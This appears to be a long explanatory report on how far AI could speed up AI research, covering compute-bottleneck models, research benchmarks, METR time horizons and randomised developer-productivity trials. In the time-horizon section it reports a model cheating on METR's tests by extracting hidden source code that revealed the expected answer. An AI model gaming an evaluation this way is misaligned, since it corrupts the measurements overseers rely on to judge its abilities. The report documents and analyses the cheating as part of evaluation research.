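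Published conversions differ even more widely. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8 to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. If that means ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, the required uplift is about 40, which corresponds to a labour weight of only 0.25. With Greenblatt's own weight, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant productivity in a looser sense than researcher uplift. For smaller speedups, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

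All of these figures assume that AI leaves experiment compute unchanged. Kwa writes that compute is in practice tripling every year. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, algorithmic progress would be 5.1 times as fast. AI would account for a factor of 2 and the extra compute for a factor of 2.5.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If it increases compute in proportion to their productivity, a research speedup of 2.5 requires a productivity uplift of only 2.5 instead of 5.3.

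### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, the same threshold as in the simple growth model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. At Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, r would have to be above 1.8, which is higher than most central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

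They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so the increase in compute per employee indicates how readily companies substituted compute for researchers. The data are 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58 when they measured compute by its raw amount, which makes the two easy substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

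The estimates conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of raw compute fell, companies spent a smaller share of their research budgets on wages, which is what one would expect if compute could replace labour. But their largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies shift spending towards these experiments even as they become more expensive, labour probably can't replace them.

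Both estimates have problems. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the lower estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The higher estimate relies on better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the adjustment changed it completely. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and much of the wage data comes from job postings and salary websites.

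This evidence doesn't even establish whether σ is above or below 1. Better records of research compute would help. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Bottlenecks in other fields

Evidence from the rest of science suggests stronger limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Charles Jones behind the growth model, models research as a set of tasks combined through a CES function. People do some of the tasks and machines do others, and a laboratory pays for them all out of a fixed budget. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found signs of bottlenecks in every field, with the median field equivalent to a σ of 0.5. That study compared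 teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast when σ is 0.5. Removing the machines' share of the delay gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on people for the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, the overall factor falls to 1.44.

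The maximum speedup rises steeply when AI also takes over tasks from people. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and at 90 per cent up to 225 times. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, rather than by comparison with the industrial revolution. In his main example, AI cannot produce that speedup until it does about half of the tasks that people now do, however well it does them. To produce it at 60 per cent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80 per cent only about 10 times.

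In this model, a huge uplift in coding alone is therefore a weaker sign that AI research is accelerating than a smaller uplift across most of a researcher's work. Jones gives an example from economics, his own field. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI research. Jones expects the largest gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much smaller gains where experiments are a large share, such as drug development. AI research resembles both, since its experiments need a lot of computing power but consist entirely of software.

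### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee and that each copy could think 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, research labour would rise 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

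The researchers guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. One said that compute was already limiting research and had created a backlog of experiments.

Much of the 900-fold increase in labour comes from extra copies, which help less than extra speed, so a speedup of at most 20-fold does not necessarily imply a severe bottleneck. Greenblatt's formula, applied to the 30-fold increase in thinking speed alone, gives a research speedup of about 6.5 and a pace of progress of about 4.7, well within the researchers' range. In a later analysis, Forethought assumed that fully automating AI research would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

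These interviews deserve only modest weight. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They also gave their views in March 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers, especially on whether better research could make up for a shortage of chips.

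### Ways around the limit

Research needs experiments, and the same chips can run more of them if each one needs less compute. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If better software halves the compute needed for a given capability, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at that level. Because both inputs double, the threshold for r in the Cobb-Douglas case falls from 1.8 back to 1.

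A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the best current models matter, and that efficiency gains don't increase the number of these because the best models also grow. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also notes that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. The field also gained many researchers in those years, but if they made up for the missing experiments, then labour was replacing compute, which the sceptic denies.

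The interviewed researchers thought AI could speed up small experiments the most, since these are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them. But small experiments can't test every idea, because some techniques work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training models on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2. A laboratory would have to find the smallest scale at which each idea can be tested fairly, and some ideas would still need large runs.

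The researchers disagreed about how much AI could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought people already choose them well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing well could help a great deal. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Economic estimates of σ leave out this effect because they measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not better ones.

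Another option is more efficient code, which gets more experiments out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut training time for language models by only 1 per cent. One of the researchers said that companies already optimise their use of chips heavily, especially for large experiments. METR (2026) warned in July that agents might find good solutions to textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. AI could also save compute by catching subtle mistakes before an experiment starts and by stopping unpromising runs early.

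Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work. In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits total output, but a company choosing between methods can drop the ones that need too much compute and concentrate on the rest.

Greenblatt has a more basic objection to calculating ceilings from CES. The calculation assumes that labour and compute matter equally today, which would be a remarkable coincidence because compute has grown much faster than labour. If they mattered equally at some point in the past, σ is 0.71, and compute has since grown 100-fold relative to labour, then unlimited labour could speed up progress more than 140-fold from today's level, instead of about sixfold. The ceiling could still be low if compute was the scarcer input from the beginning. But then extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing even in the early 2010s, when AI companies had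 far less compute, and Greenblatt doubts this.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare today's companies with an imaginary one that has the same compute but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is weaker than it sounds because a bottleneck can make losses larger than gains. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, slowing researchers down by a factor of 30 makes progress about 9 times slower, but speeding them up by the same factor makes it only about 3 times faster.

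Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

The evidence from 2026 fits the view that compute isn't yet a hard limit, but it doesn't test the replies separately. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But a company that is adding chips can keep accelerating even if labour is a poor substitute for compute. A cleaner test would give comparable teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute for experiments, and measure how much less the teams with less compute achieve.

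## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

The feedback loop requires AI that can do AI research. The most direct way to test for this is to give a model a research task, score the result and compare it with people's results on the same task. Evaluators can do this without access to a company's internal records and can repeat it with every new model. However, the scores measure how well a model does research tasks, not how much it speeds up research.

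### RE-Bench and the effect of time

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in research engineering, the part of AI research that consists of building and improving systems. One task was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing what the script did. Another was to predict good settings for a large training run from a series of small ones. Each task came with a working but poor solution, a scoring program and access to AI chips. The starting solution scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1, so that results could be averaged across tasks.

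Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82 per cent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 per cent. AI agents, models that can run commands and act on the results over many steps, attempted the same tasks.

Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but people gained more from extra time. Most research projects last weeks or months, so the two-hour result was a poor guide to how much research those agents could have taken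 over.

RE-Bench is no longer very useful as a separate test, because its human attempts last at most eight hours and leading models now complete tasks that take people much longer. METR has merged its tasks into a larger collection. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent in that competition has to improve on the accumulated work of many contributors, which is harder than beating what one expert can do in a working day.

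AI systems also saturated other research benchmarks quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results, given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Scores on SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years.

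Models still have room to improve on some benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November on which the best model scores 12 per cent. Its eleven domains include AI self-improvement, but also law, finance and biology, so the overall score doesn't measure AI research specifically. In July, METR proposed a metric called the expenditure horizon for optimisation problems, where a solution can keep getting better. The metric also works with older suites such as RE-Bench and MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning engineering tasks.

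Rapid saturation is a particular nuisance for anyone watching for an acceleration, because the faster models improve, the sooner a benchmark wears out.

### The time horizon

The time horizon partly solves this problem by putting tasks of very different lengths on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR computes it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

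probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work on its own, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

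From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At these rates, the horizon's growth rose from about threefold a year to about tenfold.

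Long horizons are hard to measure because METR can't reliably fit the far end of the curve without tasks that the model fails. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following month, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR treated any result above 16 hours on that collection as unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks. Extending the scale further is expensive because a human baseline for a month-long task requires paying several experts for a month each, and some of them will fail.

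Cheating can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. At a doubling time of four months, that difference is about a year and a half of progress.

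Human task time may also be an uneven unit for measuring AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made some earlier progress look faster than it was. It is less likely to explain the recent pace, because the leading models passed that range some time ago, and outside it difficulty rises roughly as assumed.

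The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in them could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

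*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic complaint that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 scored. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its score by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. METR's larger collection of tasks reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Anthropic's optimisation test

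Anthropic gives every model it releases the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

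Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it recommends using the results only to compare models with each other and with the human. A 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. The comparisons also depend on the scale used. Mythos Preview's speedup is thirteen times the human's, but it is nearly three times the human's when measured by how often the running time was halved. Mythos Preview halved it 5.7 times, the human twice and Opus 4 about 1.6 times. The human figure comes from less than a day's work, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get with more time.

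The test does show that models overtook people within a year at a small but real part of AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic also published a trial that was closer to a whole project. Claude agents had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0 per cent, for a result no better than the weak supervisor's own, to 100 per cent, for a result as good as training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

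The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where a company would want to use the method. A high score on the small version was therefore an imperfect guide to whether the method would work at production scale.

### Choosing the next step

Writing fast code and raising a given score don't require much research taste. Anthropic tested taste using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus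 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because it chose moments where it knew the human's decision could be improved. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had made a strong decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

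Researchers don't know in advance whether a decision will be a detour, so the two results need to be combined. If a share d of all decisions are detours, the model has the better idea in 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d) of cases. That exceeds one half only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions are detours. The judge may have rated some pairs as equally good, which would make the models look better than this. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number alone, because every model faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, a difference of 13 points is only just large enough to rule out chance.

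### Taste as a saving of compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with people more fairly. It uses eight research tasks built by P-Zero Research, Jaffe and Sherburn's organisation, and splits the work between two roles. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but can't write or run any experiment code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked the same way, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for judging the models.

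Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficiency in the use of experiments. A model that needs 20 hours on the chip to match the expert's result from 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

Better taste has the same effect as more experiment compute, so it affects whether scarce chips will cap the research speedup. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, multiplying a whole company's effective experiment compute by 2.3 would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast on the same chips. Extra thinking may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, which cost 53 per cent more and got 1.38 times as much out of its compute, though the confidence interval of 0.86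 to 2.18 includes no gain.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's regardless of compute, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have rapidly become quicker at reaching a good result, while the best result they can reach has improved no faster than before. A forecaster who saw only the first trend would expect a much more sudden change than one who saw only the second.

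The models did worse without a clear target. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and gave only a general description of the aim. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and a weaker model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

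The models were also weak at distinguishing real improvements from random variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check, whereas the people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile, in which case the test doesn't measure whether models are capable of it.

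If these gains in taste carried over to frontier research, they would strengthen the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop falls short of sustaining itself, but they left taste out. Jaffe and Sherburn include it and find that the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, which seems right because it goes from eight tasks on single chips to companies that run vast numbers of chips.

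### Choosing the problem

TasteVal does not test the choice of research problem. Tests of that choice mostly compare models' preferences with those of human researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and used the considered preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answer. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026.

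| Test | The model's job | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design experiments for a given problem | Best expert attempt = 1 | 2.3 |
| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two proposals | Researchers agree 77% of the time | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Propose new research | Match between human researchers = 100% | 18% for ideas, 26% for literature cited |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the paired proposals, so Claude Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement. Zhong and colleagues found that models could take up the same topics and methods as a research community but seldom came up with the specific approaches the community later pursued.

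Models look much better at choosing experiments than at choosing problems, partly because the tests are scored differently. TasteVal scores a model by what happened when someone ran its experiments. The other two tests score agreement with people, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. *TastyBench* instead used how quickly papers gain citations. Models predicted this badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

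METR's November update includes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's own staff rated them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These ratings are opinions, but they are harder to dismiss because designing evaluations is METR's job and its staff would have used the models' designs.

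### Test scores and real work

Most of these tests give a full description of the task and a clear standard of success, both of which real research often lacks. According to company figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents at OpenAI complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The company's GPT-6 Astra has about the same success rate on METR tasks that are a working week long. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the horizon is at least ten times shorter on OpenAI's own work than on METR's tasks. Success at OpenAI also varies widely by type of task. The agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

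METR's method explains some of the gap. METR compares models with people who are new to the task, as a freelancer or a recent hire would be. These people take longer than someone who already knows the project. A task that takes METR's testers a week might take an OpenAI researcher much less time.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is larger still for reliable work. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If that continued, the fast doubling times in the tests would be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over research.

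His multiples are probably too high to take literally. He derived the benchmark side from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of METR's direct measurements, and an 80 per cent standard is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80 per cent horizon. But the direction of the gap fits other evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

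How much time an AI agent saves the people who use it depends on how easily they can spot its failures, as well as on how often it succeeds. Even an agent that succeeds at most tasks can waste time if its failures are hard to spot. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) therefore tested people working with AI. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, much like the task in RE-Bench. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because the study compared two AI models, it didn't measure how much either group gained over working without AI.

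## Controlled trials of developer productivity

Measuring how much AI speeds someone up requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken them without it, which nobody observes. Survey respondents have to guess. Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead because keen users may be faster workers anyway, and comparing one person's tasks with and without AI can mislead because people turn to AI for the tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough tasks, those where AI is allowed will be about as hard as those where it isn't, so a large difference in time probably comes from AI.

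Most early trials found that AI helped. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites one that measured a 55.8 per cent speedup on a small, self-contained task. It also cites trials at three companies in which 4,867 developers completed about 26 per cent more tasks with AI. Borg (2025) found a median time saving of 30.7 per cent in a trial from late 2024. But small, self-contained tasks are unlike most software work, and counting completed tasks can mislead because AI may lead people to split the same work into more pieces.

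### METR's trial of early 2025

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use any AI tools they wanted, including none, or had to work without generative AI. Most of those using AI worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks in advance mattered because developers wrote more code when they had AI, so counting lines would have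 shown a gain.

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. With AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw gap was 34 per cent, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, even with a detailed description of the trial. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted a cut of 38 per cent.

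Tasks took the developers 1.19 times as long with AI, so they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. They believed the tasks took 0.8 times as long, which would be 1.25 times their usual speed. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI, relative to working without it, by a factor of about 1.5. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long but misjudged how AI affected their speed.

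Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The trial was too small to measure how much each contributed.

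The slowdown finding is now out of date. Becker and colleagues expected that faster and more reliable AI might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and the models they tested are nearly two years old. Even at the time, the result was a poor guide to other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials might have found if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Without any further progress in AI, the results range from tasks taking 55 per cent less time to almost three times as long. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is less dated, because it depends on people's judgement as well as on the tools.

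### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again assigned each task at random, but paid only $50 an hour.

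| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup, but there were only ten of them, and they had more practice with AI by then. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than estimated. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

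### Missing developers and missing tasks

The main reason is that people who expect a lot from AI increasingly refuse to work without it. Some developers turned down the follow-up because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR (2026) that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

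A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight ten-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a saving of 30 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

METR's view that the missing developers and tasks bias the result downwards assumes that they benefit more from AI. The first trial showed that developers can expect a benefit and not get one, and some people just enjoy working with AI. The lower pay probably also deterred some developers. Still, if a developer expects to save 18 hours out of 20, an error as large as the average one in the first trial would leave most of that saving. METR's assumption is reasonable for tasks like that, but less secure for developers who have only a general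 preference for AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the selection could matter. It finds an overall speedup of 6 per cent in METR's data, which rises to 20 per cent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. That is still much smaller than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026, although they had better models and did different work.

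Besides the selection problem, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, for example with more or fewer tests, which comparing times doesn't capture.

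### From software developers to AI research

A trial of open-source developers is only indirect evidence about AI research, but there are few alternatives. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised, all of which appeared between 2022 and 2025. In a later trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the difference in time between the groups wasn't statistically significant. That trial is about learning a new tool, which is a small part of a researcher's job.

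METR's November pilot, which compared Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, comes closer because its task was AI research engineering, but all participants had access to AI. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned researchers at a leading AI company to work with or without AI, or to have covered projects that consist largely of big experiments. Such projects would need a different measure, because hours of human work don't include time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

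METR's two trials measured something close to coding uplift, so the research speedup they imply is smaller than the effects they measured. With the same weights as for the laboratory whose coding uplift was 8, the returning developers' factor of 1.22 corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.10 and a research speedup of 1.06. If AI had doubled their coding speed, research would have sped up by only a fifth.

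Measured uplift also depends on the choice of tasks, because AI changes which work is worth doing. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on core code that AI can't speed up. AI then lets the researcher build data dashboards 20 times as fast as by hand, so the researcher moves ten hours a week to building them. On the old tasks, the uplift is 1. The new week's work would have taken 230 hours by hand, so on the new tasks the uplift is 5.75. If the researcher chooses sensibly, the dashboards are worth at least the ten hours of core code they replaced, but less than the 200 hours of core code that building them by hand would have replaced. The value of the week's work therefore rises by a factor of between 1 and 5.75.

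METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) draws the same distinction between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. A trial will tend to understate the gain in value if its task list dates from before AI, and to overstate it if the list dates from after. METR's follow-up trial may have had both problems, since some developers had moved towards work that suits AI while others withheld such work from the trial.

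Trials are also slow. METR published the follow-up six months after starting it. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as it was doing by November 2026, it roughly triples during a trial that long. A precise estimate for the average model in the trial would then be a poor guide to the latest one.

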